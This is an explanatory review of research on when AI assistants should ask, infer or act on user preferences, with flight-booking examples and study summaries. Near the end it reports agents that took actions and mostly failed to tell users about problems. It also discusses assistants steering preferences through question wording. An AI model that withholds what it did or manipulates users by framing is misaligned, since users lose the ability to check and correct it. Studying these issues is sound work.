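The number of flights doesn't appear in the formula because an answer the traveller gives during the first booking can serve twenty bookings, just as an answer on a form can, as long as the assistant stores it. The usual argument that one advance answer serves many decisions is therefore an argument for memory. Without memory, the assistant would have to ask during all twenty bookings, for a total burden of 20. If it loses the answer from the form, the traveller has to answer both the form's question and the one asked during booking.

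The formula also assumes that both answers are equally good, which the email experiment gives reason to doubt. Suppose the traveller always answers correctly with both tickets in view, but only 85% of the time on the form. If the assistant starts with a 60% belief in "cheapest", an answer given with the tickets in view is worth 3.2 and one given on the form about 2.2. With a 70% chance that the choice arises, the form question has a net value of 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.4, or about 1.1, and waiting has a net value of 0.7 × (3.2 − 1), or about 1.5. Waiting is therefore better, even though the form question is less of a burden. With these numbers, the form answer would have to be right about 94% of the time to be the better choice, and an answer that is out of date by the time the traveller flies counts as wrong. If nobody can reach the traveller at the time of the booking, however, a form answer that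 is right 85% of the time is well worth having.

### Predicting from other people's choices

An assistant can avoid both problems if it can work out the answer from choices that people have already made. Collaborative filtering, which shops and streaming services use to recommend products, does this by finding people whose known choices resemble the user's and using their other choices to predict the user's. Serramia and colleagues proposed using this method to set rules for AI assistants. They would turn a prediction into a rule only when it was strong and well supported, and would still consider asking the user directly about sensitive matters.

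Wu and colleagues tested a similar idea on 205 people. Participants imagined training a personal assistant. For each piece of data it wanted to share, they could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for this occasion and ask to be consulted again next time. The researchers combined collaborative filtering with a language model that was given each person's earlier decisions. The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of the quarter or so for which its confidence was highest. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, it got 66.9% right. Adding decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised this by 10.8 percentage points.

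About 69% of the decisions in the test were to share, so a system that always shared would have done slightly better than the one with no history. The full system did clearly better than that, but it would still have shared about 15% of the data that people wanted to withhold.

The test also left out every decision for which the participant had said "ask me next time". When a task needed the data, participants on average chose "always" 34% of the time and "never" 11% of the time, and wanted the assistant to ask again more than half the time. The 85% accuracy therefore applies only to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance.

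For less sensitive preferences, an assistant can do fairly well by relying on the average of other people's tastes. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how simulated users wanted an assistant to explain its answers to medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems. Scores ran from 0, for a response written with no knowledge of the user's preferences, to 100, for one written with complete knowledge. An assistant that asked nothing and used the average user's preferences scored between 72 and 82.

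The researchers' own system, CAPE, first learns which preferences tend to go together, such as wanting detailed explanations and wanting worked examples. It then asks a new user five questions and infers the rest of their preferences from the answers. CAPE scored between 77 and 87, so asking the five questions gained only four to six points over the average. When the researchers removed what CAPE had learned about these links, asking more questions barely improved on the average.

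A language model simply told to ask informative questions scored between 18 and 31. The model was small and had no data about other users, so the result is stronger evidence for using population data than against asking questions. The simulated users also gave consistent answers, which real people often don't.

Knowing much more about a person helps a model predict their answers, but less than one might expect. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then tried to answer questions from a long-running social survey as each person would. In the current version of the study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model got 60.4% right from demographic details alone. Always giving the most common answer would have got 59.3%. The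 interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly reports that models given more than 500 of a person's earlier answers reached about 88% of that person's own consistency.

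The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of what people did in economic games played for real money. Those games involve trust and generosity rather than tastes in travel, so the result may not apply to buying a ticket. But it suggests that an assistant can learn a lot about someone's opinions without getting better at predicting how they will spend money.

### Training on simulated people

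Predicting from other users requires data about other users, which a new product doesn't have and which people may not want to share. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, replaced them with simulated people. They gave a language model 1,000 invented profiles based on US census statistics, and had it generate a week of activities for each one and react to an assistant's offers of help. This produced about 100,000 training examples, labelled with five kinds of preference:

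- when to interrupt
- which areas of life matter most
- how much the assistant may do alone
- how it should phrase things
- how it should adapt to the setting

The researchers trained a model small enough to run on a phone to recognize which of these preferences mattered in a situation and respond accordingly. The assistant then adapts to its user without further training. A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. For each kind of preference, the assistant averages these numbers for the user's descriptions of what they wanted and subtracts the average for replies they rejected. It adds a multiple of the difference to its internal numbers when it writes later replies. The multiple grows if the user keeps making the same complaint and shrinks if they stop.

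In simulation, the untrained model chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 14% of the time, and the trained model 82%. Adapting the trained model to each simulated user did not improve this further by a statistically significant amount on unfamiliar activities. Training on 1,000 profiles was no better overall than training on 100, probably because the extra profiles mostly repeated preferences already in the training data. The results also depended heavily on which model simulated the user. The adapted assistant's timing was right 88% of the time with GPT-4.1, which had also helped generate the training data, and 55% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.

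Xuan and colleagues also showed 34 people pairs of replies to everyday situations. The participants preferred the personalized reply 62% of the time. But the system had personalized those replies for simulated people, so this result shows that the replies suited the situations, not that the system had learned what the participants wanted. The participants' explanations are more informative, because they show that people tended to care about the same things, such as timing and control, but had different preferences about them. An assistant can therefore learn from simulated people that some travellers care about stopovers, but it still has to learn from each traveller whether a stopover is acceptable.

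### People with unusual tastes

A guess based on the population works best for people who resemble the majority. In *When to Ask a Question*, a paper for the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) examine who is worse off when an assistant guesses and how much of a burden asking them would be.

In their model, each person has *n* yes-or-no preferences about a result and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. A share α of people belong to the first group. Each preference departs from the group's usual taste with probability *p*. The assistant knows α and *p* but not which group the person is in, and it can't ask directly, because people may have no name for their group or may not want to reveal it. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the others. If *B* of its guesses are wrong, the person's utility is:

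U = n − k − B

A question therefore costs as much as a wrong guess.

Suppose a trip involves ten choices between a cheaper and a more comfortable option. Nine in ten travellers usually want the cheaper option and the tenth usually wants the more comfortable one, but each wants the other option 5% of the time. The assistant can guess all ten choices, or ask about one and use the answer to guess the other nine.

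| | Savers (90%) | Comfort-seekers (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| One question | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it does best on average by always choosing the cheaper option, which is wrong for comfort-seekers almost every time. Asking one question would leave each saver about 1.4 worse off and each comfort-seeker about 7.6 better off. But there are nine savers for every comfort-seeker, so asking lowers the average, and an assistant that maximizes the average won't ask. The ordinary calculation of a question's value leads to this result even if the assistant isn't biased against comfort-seekers and its estimate of their number is correct.

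Park, Donahue and Raghavan show that when one group is much larger and there are few preferences to settle, asking nothing can be best on average, however consistent each group is. Questions become more valuable when the groups are closer in size or when one answer helps with more decisions. If the travellers were evenly split, the same question would raise the average from 5 to 8.1. With thirty choices instead of ten, it would raise the average from 25.8 to 26.2, even with a 90–10 split. As *p* approaches one half, an answer barely helps predict the person's other preferences, and asking is no longer worthwhile.

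The authors then change the goal by giving extra weight to people who get poor results. Their measure of welfare is:

W = E[U^(1−γ)] / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0, this is the ordinary average. The higher γ is, the more the worst results count. With a higher γ, the assistant may do better to hedge by choosing some options that suit each group. It may also do better to ask more questions, but only up to a point. In one case with 25 preferences, the best number of questions rose from four to six as γ went from 2 to 5, then fell to two when γ reached 10. This happens because each question lowers utility so much in the model. Someone who answers a question about every preference gets exactly what they want but has a utility of 0, the same as someone for whom every guess was wrong.

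The pattern was simpler when questions carried a smaller penalty. In an experiment using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, each person's top two counted as the ones they wanted, and a question carried 0.3 times the penalty of a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the best average result. The best number was nine with γ at 5 and ten with γ at 10. Asking about all ten kinds left everyone with a utility of 7.

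The model assumes that questions burden everyone equally and that the assistant knows the population's preferences exactly, and real people don't divide into two groups. But there is some evidence that accuracy is unequal among real users. Wu and colleagues' system was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% of the time for the fifth it predicted worst. Ranking people by accuracy will always produce some gap, but the worst-predicted users' decisions also varied more from one area of life to another. One person shared data freely for travel and health but usually refused for shopping and finance, and the system predicted their decisions correctly only 49% of the time. Still, confident predictions based on other users were right 99.5% of the time for the best-predicted group and 89.5% for the worst. When those predictions were wrong, the language model tended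 to follow them.

### Whom to ask

People whom population data describe badly would gain most from being asked about their preferences, but an assistant can't easily tell who they are. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their best-predicted and worst-predicted users in trust in AI, frequency of use or concern about privacy. An assistant probably has to ask everyone something to find the people with unusual tastes.

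An easy question asked in advance is well suited to this. In the example with ten choices, asking everyone one question lowers the average only because the burden of answering is 1. If the burden were less than about 0.55, asking would raise the average as well as help the comfort-seekers. A question on a sign-up form, with a burden of 0.4, would do both, provided the traveller goes on to face those choices.

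The assistant can then save its more demanding questions for the people who gave the less common answer. In the example, 86% of travellers would give the savers' answer, and a second question would waste their time. The other 14% would ask for comfort, but about a third of them would be savers making an exception. Asking everyone in this 14% a second question would leave them about 1.3 better off on average, even after deducting the full 1 for asking it.

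## Asking at the moment of decision

A question on a sign-up form has to be general, because nobody knows yet which flights will be on sale. "Do you prefer cheap or direct flights?" leaves out how much more the direct flight costs, how long the layover would be and who is paying. An assistant that has already found two tickets to Lisbon can ask whether it is worth $120 more to fly direct and avoid a four-hour layover in Madrid.

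Those details can change the answer. Suppose a traveller will choose a direct flight if it adds no more than $90 to a fare they pay themselves, or $170 to one their employer pays. They take ten trips of each kind, and in each set the direct flight costs an extra $20 on one trip, $40 on the next, and so on up to $200. They want the direct flight on four of the trips they pay for and eight of the trips their employer pays for. "Direct" is an honest answer on the form because it is what they want on twelve of the twenty trips, but an assistant that always follows it will book the wrong ticket on the other eight. The traveller could prevent this by stating both limits in advance, if they knew them and guessed that the assistant would need them.

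Waiting also spares the traveller questions that turn out not to matter. If the direct flight is also the cheapest, the assistant can buy it without knowing whether the traveller cares about price or about avoiding a layover.

### Preferences that depend on the problem

*PrefDisco*, the test of just-in-time questions, starts from the idea that a person's preferences depend on the situation. In one example, Alice asks the same medical question twice. She wants precise technical terms when she is studying for an exam, but plain language when she is facing an emergency herself. A stored preference for technical terms would give her the wrong kind of answer in the emergency.

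For each pairing of a person with a problem, a preference profile lists only the attributes of an answer that matter. Each attribute has a value, such as "little jargon", and a weight *w* for its importance, and the weights add up to 1. A language model grades the answer from 1 to 5 on each attribute, and the overall score is the weighted sum of these grades, *g*:

PrefAlign = Σ w × g

Suppose that in the emergency Alice weights empathy at 0.7 and plain language at 0.3. A plainly worded but cold answer, with grades of 2 for empathy and 5 for plain language, scores 2.9. A warm answer full of jargon, with the grades reversed, scores 4.1.

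The researchers took 100 problems from each of ten existing tests, which covered mathematics, logic, science, medicine and social reasoning. They paired each problem with ten of 100 invented people, for 10,000 combinations. Each of 21 models answered under three conditions: with only the problem, with up to five turns to question a simulated user, and with the full preference profile. The simulated users answered only what the model asked.

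In 61 of the 210 pairings of a model with a test (29%), answers written after the model asked questions suited the user less well than answers written with no attempt to personalize. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to match the user's preferences better. But when the researchers made models ask two, four or eight questions, the extra questions improved the match on social reasoning and worsened it on mathematics and science.

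The models' answers also became less accurate with personalization. They got 65.2% of problems right with no personalization, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking. About two-thirds of the drop occurred even when the models already had the preferences and asked no questions. This is stronger evidence that those models were bad at adapting their answers than that asking is a bad way to learn preferences.

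The models date from 2025 or earlier. The preferences concern how to explain something, and may differ from preferences about what to buy. The researchers gave their invented users preferences that depend on the problem, so the results can't show how much real people's preferences vary from problem to problem. Three people checked a sample of the judgments about which attributes mattered, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

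### An early comparison with advance preferences

Researchers compared the two approaches directly before assistants used language models. In *Preference-Guided Planning*, Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018) used a planner, a program that divides a job into smaller jobs until it reaches steps it can carry out. To build a house, for example, it might plan the foundation, walls and roof, then divide the foundation into digging, laying steel bars and pouring concrete. At many points it can choose between methods, and a human adviser can tell it which to prefer.

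In one version, the adviser stated all these preferences before planning began. In another, the planner estimated how promising each method was, turned the estimates into probabilities, and asked the adviser only when its uncertainty passed a fixed threshold. The researchers tested both versions on twelve kinds of problem, including stacking blocks and the card game Freecell.

The planner used the upfront preferences at least 20% less often than the ones it had requested. Some upfront preferences concerned situations that never arose. Others matched what the planner would have done anyway. When an upfront preference applied, it changed the planner's decision 77% of the time, compared with 87% for a requested one. With the same number of preferences, the planner also solved more problems when it asked for them.

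Asking during the task was not enough by itself: questions asked at random moments did worse than upfront advice in nine of the twelve kinds of problem. Upfront advice also worked well when the adviser could easily foresee what would matter. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the simple rule of avoiding empty pegs where possible led to shorter solutions.

The experiment's main weakness is that Das and colleagues played the advisers themselves and tested no other users. Their "preferences" were also tips on solving a puzzle efficiently, which can be right or wrong, unlike a taste for direct flights. The experiment supports the claim that people waste effort when they give instructions for situations they can't foresee, but it doesn't show whether travellers answer more truthfully when they can see the tickets.

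### Preferences that form during the answer

Many psychologists think people often have no settled preference until someone asks, unlike the traveller so far, who already had one for the assistant to find. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires to distinguish the possibilities. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. On the third view, people put a preference together while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind.

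The best-known evidence comes from gambling. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), people chose between two bets and later put a price on each. They often chose the safer bet but put the higher price on the riskier one. The two researchers repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with chips worth 25 cents each. One pair of bets was:

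| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | Gain of 9 chips |
| Riskier bet | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | Gain of 9 chips |

Gamblers chose the safer bet and the riskier one about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for, about 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer one.

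Someone who sticks to both answers can lose money without placing a bet. Suppose they own the riskier bet, prefer the safer one, and value the safer bet at 8 chips and the riskier one at 11. They will swap the riskier bet for the safer one, sell that for 8 chips, and buy back the riskier bet for 11. They end up with the bet they started with and 3 fewer chips.

Slovic attributes the reversal to what each question makes people focus on. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they give more weight to the chance of winning. In a later experiment, replacing some of the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners reduced the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts.

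A person's answers can depend on which of two reasonable questions the researcher asks. A traveller might choose a direct flight that costs $120 more when they see both tickets, yet give a figure below $120 when the assistant asks how much more they would pay to fly direct. This differs from response instability, in which a person answers the same question differently on two occasions.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They offered special incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and considered whether participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes and made one bet better than the other on average, and still found many reversals, so the effect isn't limited to options that are equally good. But two later teams eliminated the effect in markets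 where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Experience can evidently make preferences more consistent, at least about bets.

### Helping people work out what they want

If people form preferences while answering, an assistant needs to give them something to form a preference about. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses the example of someone buying their first hiking boots. A beginner who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, can't say what depth they want, however well the assistant words the question.

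A product's features can be divided into three kinds, named with terms from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they can judge an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation before they can judge a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two similar fabrics. A feature's kind can differ from person to person.

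Researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. They then stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. The researchers recruited this small and mostly young group by word of mouth. They also counted any written answer as a preference, so the figures may include answers that people made up to fill in the form.

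The main experiment tested five models as shopping assistants for clothes, films and books, with 100 simulated shoppers in each category. The researchers based each shopper on a real customer and chose a target item that the customer had bought or rated highly. At first, shoppers were aware of only a few of their preferences. The average clothes shopper had views on about four of the 37 features that described the target. Shoppers became aware of other preferences only when the assistant asked about them, showed an example or gave an explanation, depending on the feature. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searched the catalogue and recommended five items. It succeeded if the shopper picked the target.

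No model succeeded more than 56% of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time on average when given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper discover them. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. Its searching ability was the same, so most of that difference must come from the conversation.

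The models asked plenty of questions, but many were poor. About a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. None of the models explained a technical feature unless asked, even though their instructions summarized the three kinds of feature. They showed examples but often described only the features the shopper already knew about. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its average success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Access to the shoppers' past purchases and ratings did not significantly improve results for either of the two models that had it.

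GPT-5.2 also tended to stop too soon. In one conversation, a shopper wanted a medium dress with a simple round neck. The model showed four dresses and asked about length, sleeves, colour and anything to avoid. The shopper preferred a short dress but was open to any sleeves and flexible about colour. GPT-5.2 recorded sleeves and colour as open and proposed to start its final search. Saracay and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is reluctant to use up the shopper's time while important preferences are still undeveloped. They present the conversation as representative but don't report how often a "flexible" answer led the model to stop. GPT-5.2 did, though, end 37% of its conversations after two turns.

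Whether it was wrong to stop depends on what "flexible" means. The person may not have seen anything to have an opinion about yet, in which case showing two contrasting dresses would help more than asking another question. Or they may really not mind; the sweater experiment counted "I don't care" as a settled preference. In the simulation, the answer could even be an error. Another shopper claimed to be open to any neckline, although the target dress had a collar, because the software had misread the question. An assistant that always kept probing after hearing "flexible" would annoy people who meant it.

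The simulation also leaves out Slovic's point that asking about a preference can help shape it. Each shopper has a fixed target, and the assistant either brings out preferences that match it or fails to. The experiment therefore tests whether assistants help people learn about their options, but it can't detect an assistant that talks people into wanting something else.

Designers can train models to help people work out what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for doing this with simulated users whose goals are still unformed. The trained models did better in three kinds of task, and they also did better with real users.

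### Which kind of question to ask first

An assistant can ask someone about an attribute, such as what kind of film they like, or ask them to react to particular films. In *When and How to Ask*, Xia, Zhang and Wang (2026) showed 328 people eight prepared conversations, in which the user's wishes ranged from vague to precise, and had them choose the reply they preferred. People mostly chose questions about attributes when the wishes were vague. As the wishes became more precise, more people chose replies that offered particular items, and by the later stages these replies were more popular. Only 21% thought questions about attributes were sufficient in every situation, and only 25% thought so of questions about items.

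The researchers then took real conversations about films and had people label more than 2,000 points where the system needed to learn a preference. The most common label, at 47%, was a mix of both kinds of question. The labellers agreed moderately well on which kind of question to ask, but poorly on whether to ask one at all.

This order can still work for beginners who need examples, because people can usually answer some attribute questions without help. In the shopping experiment, film genre was a search feature for every simulated viewer, while twist endings and anti-heroes almost always required an example. A sensible assistant would start with the questions people can answer, use the answers to find a few good options, and then ask people to compare them. For the Lisbon trip, it would ask about dates first and then show the two tickets.

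Xia and colleagues measured which replies people liked when reading someone else's conversation. They did not test whether the same order helps people choose films they go on to enjoy.

### When the question steers the answer

If people construct preferences while answering, an AI system has reason to ask carefully at the moment of decision, but less reason to trust the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes asking about a preference as an intervention in how that preference forms. It cites the finding that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. The order of questions can also change the answers.

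An assistant could easily steer the traveller in this way. "Would you like to save $120?" favours the cheap ticket, and "Would you like to skip the four-hour wait?" favours the direct one. Suppose 30% of travellers have no preference beforehand and accept whichever ticket the question favours, while the other 70% have firm preferences, split 60 to 40 in favour of the cheap ticket. With the first wording, 72% will choose the cheap ticket. With the second, only 42% will. The wording reverses the majority even though most travellers choose the same ticket both times, and the assistant can't tell from a single answer whether the traveller had a firm preference.

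This breaks one of the conditions for calculating a question's value, which is that asking changes only the assistant's belief. An assistant that treats every answer as a report of an existing preference will overestimate what it has learned. The traveller's later satisfaction doesn't show that the preference already existed either. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak, so a traveller whom the assistant nudged towards Madrid may sincerely report being happy with the choice.

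The moment of decision can itself distort preferences. People often plan to wait for a larger reward when both rewards are far off, then take the smaller one when it is within reach. Hunger and other physical states also change how impatient people are. Someone tired of planning may pay $120 to avoid a wait they would have accepted the week before. Their earlier answer may then be closer to what they would endorse on reflection, even though they had less information about the flights when they gave it.

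Being asked questions can also make people less careful about what the assistant does next. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the other half were asked none. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, the assistant might recommend a lock that someone else would install, as the person wanted, but not by the person's deadline.

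The people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. They were more likely to accept mistakes in parts of the decision they had been asked about than in other parts. The recommendations also reflected their answers, so some of the effect may come from the personalization rather than the questions themselves. Either way, if an assistant asks about the stopover and then books the wrong Friday, the user may be less likely to point out the mistake than if it had asked nothing.

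### Replies to the steering objection

Better wording can remove some of the bias. Zheng and colleagues gave each option in their experiment's questions both a benefit and a drawback. An assistant could similarly offer "$140, with a four-hour wait in Madrid" and "$260, direct". The order of the options can still bias the answer, and so can the choice of facts, since no question can include everything. If the stakes justify a second question, the assistant could reverse the framing and check whether the person gives the same answer.

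Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose limits on how they do so. The resulting preferences should rest on accurate information, be free of manipulation, and be ones the person would still endorse on reflection. By this standard, telling a beginner about lug depth is acceptable even though it creates a preference, but hiding the cheaper boots is not. The standard is harder to apply to the choice between two accurate descriptions of the same ticket, since the traveller might endorse either result.

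Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to define such preferences. People have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment, and a question can bring up others. Armstrong therefore considers every short prompt a person could receive within a brief period, such as a week, and the judgment the person would make if that prompt were the first in the period. Some prompts raise an issue the person has never thought about, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong says these hypothetical questions partly reveal a hidden preference and partly force the person to make one up. Different wordings will sometimes produce contradictory answers, but the answers won't be random, and the way they vary with the wording is informative.

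In the Lisbon flight example, then, no single answer is the traveller's preference. If they would choose the direct flight under nine wordings out of ten, the preference is fairly robust and the assistant can ask in any reasonable way. If they would choose it under only five, the wording will probably determine which flight they choose. Armstrong leaves open how to resolve contradictions between the answers.

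The proposal also supports just-in-time questions less than it first appears to. Armstrong keeps the prompts short so that an AI system has little power to change the person. The system would estimate most of the answers without asking, so Armstrong sets aside the worry that people will later rationalize their answers. A booking assistant that does ask has to pick one wording, and the traveller who hears it may stick to their answer to be consistent. The assistant can avoid that influence only by inferring what the traveller would say instead of asking.

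Asking earlier has the same problem, because the designer of a sign-up form also has to choose its wording. Inferring preferences from a year of past bookings has a similar one, since those bookings partly reflect how travel websites ranked the flights. At the moment of decision, the traveller can at least compare the actual tickets and object to how the assistant describes them. The experiments in which preference reversals disappeared suggest that experience is another source of evidence, because the participants had repeatedly lived with the results of their choices. A traveller who has spent four hours in Madrid airport probably has a firmer opinion about the stopover than one who has only read about it in a question.

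## Acting first and letting the person correct it

People often recognize a wrong result more easily than they can describe the right one, so acting first can bring out preferences that a question would miss. A traveller who has never thought about stopovers, for example, may still object on seeing "four hours in Madrid" in an itinerary. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people using a shopping agent often did not mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent going against it. Similarly, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), one person grading a language model's outputs said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading.

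People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email scenarios and asked which email they would rather have AI help with. On average, participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but the effort of writing the email predicted their choices and urgency did not. Weighting the factors by people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights taken from their choices. These differences are small, and participants ranked effort almost as high as urgency, so they were less mistaken than the paper's title suggests.

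Acting first also spares people a question when they don't mind either way. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that users sometimes answer a question even when they have no strong feelings about it, and that a system can then give the answer too much weight. If the assistant books a ticket and then tells the traveller, someone with no preference can ignore the message.

### Comparing a question with a correction

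Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's guess is wrong, *d* the chance that the person notices a mistake, *k* the cost of correcting it, and *L* the loss if nobody notices. If the person would answer truthfully, asking is better than acting when the question cost *c* is low enough:

c < p × (d × k + (1 − d) × L)

If the assistant doesn't ask, it will buy the cheap ticket to Lisbon, which is the wrong choice 40% of the time. An unnoticed mistake loses 8, because the traveller gets a ticket worth 2 instead of 10. If the airline allows free changes for a day, a corrected mistake loses only 1.

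| Mistakes the traveller notices | Asking is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| All | 0.4 |
| Three in four | 1.1 |
| Half | 1.8 |
| None | 3.2 |

If the burden of a question is set at 1, the assistant should act first only if the traveller notices at least 79% of mistakes. The last row matches the value of information in the original calculation, which treated the purchase as final. If people notice every mistake and correcting one is no more trouble than answering a question, the assistant should act no matter how unsure it is.

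Unreliable answers strengthen the case for acting first. If 15% of answers are wrong, asking lowers the chance of a mistake from 40% to 15% instead of to zero. When the traveller notices half of the mistakes, these wrong answers lower the threshold from 1.8 to 1.1, assuming that all mistakes are equally serious and equally easy to notice.

If the ticket is non-refundable, the traveller loses 8 whether or not they notice the mistake, so asking is better at any cost below 3.2. If there is a change fee of 4, asking is better at any cost below 1.6, even if the traveller notices every mistake.

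### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares how often an agent asks questions with how often people interrupt it. The researchers analysed about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code and 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the records instead of reading them themselves.

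Claude Code's default settings at the time required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of everything in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks something, or the user interrupts.

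Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, people with more practice tend to let the agent act and then correct it. But experienced users may also intervene more because they take on harder tasks, and some of the increase in automatic approval may just come from people changing a setting they disliked.

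Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. The most common reasons for each kind of stop were:

| Why Claude stopped | Why people interrupted |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches (35%) | To put Claude right or add technical details it lacked (32%) |
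| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | They had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To request passwords or access (12%) | They wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) |
| To get approval before acting (11%) | To change what they wanted (5%) |

About half the times Claude stopped, it did so to offer a choice or clarify the request. Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Anthropic also notes that features such as a planning mode may affect how often Claude asks. The data comes from one company's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly concerns software, which people can test more easily than legal or medical work.

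An interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes people miss. Suppose users correct Claude in 9% of turns. They might be catching 90% of the mistakes made by an agent that errs in 10% of turns, or half of those made by one that errs in 18%. Using the figures from the flight example, the average loss per turn would be 0.17 in the first case and 0.81 in the second.

Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared to make up only 0.8% of the actions taken by the customers' agents. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, though Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. A small share of irreversible actions can still include the most important one. For example, a booking agent might run 100 searches and make one purchase, so only about 1% of its actions would be irreversible.

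### Later figures

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different balance between questions and interruptions. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, with results updated in September. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. The paper notes that the agent stopped itself much less often than Anthropic had reported. Developers who publish their logs may not be typical, and the studies may count stops differently, so it is unclear whether Claude generally asks more often than people interrupt.

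Users also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of turns. Most corrections therefore came after the agent had stopped, and counting only interruptions will miss them.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would replace most requests for approval on several subscription plans. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of requests to perform a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them. Most single actions are probably harmless, which could explain the high approval rate, but paid testers in the company's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. A plan lets people correct the agent before it does anything they would need to undo.

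### Mistakes that people miss

A mistake about a preference can be hard to notice because the result looks fine. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents in 40 trials. In five trials, the participants failed to identify an error. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was unclear whether this was a mistake. Similarly, a traveller with a valid ticket for an indirect flight to Lisbon on Friday might never learn that there was a direct one.

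The assistant can make such mistakes easier to notice by reporting the choice it made: "I booked the $140 flight with a four-hour wait in Madrid. There is a direct one for $260." Agents don't always do this. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 earlier agents with actions that could be undone. In one condition, 12 of them acted, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The three newest models did better in a related test, always acting when the user's claim about a record was true and never when it was false.

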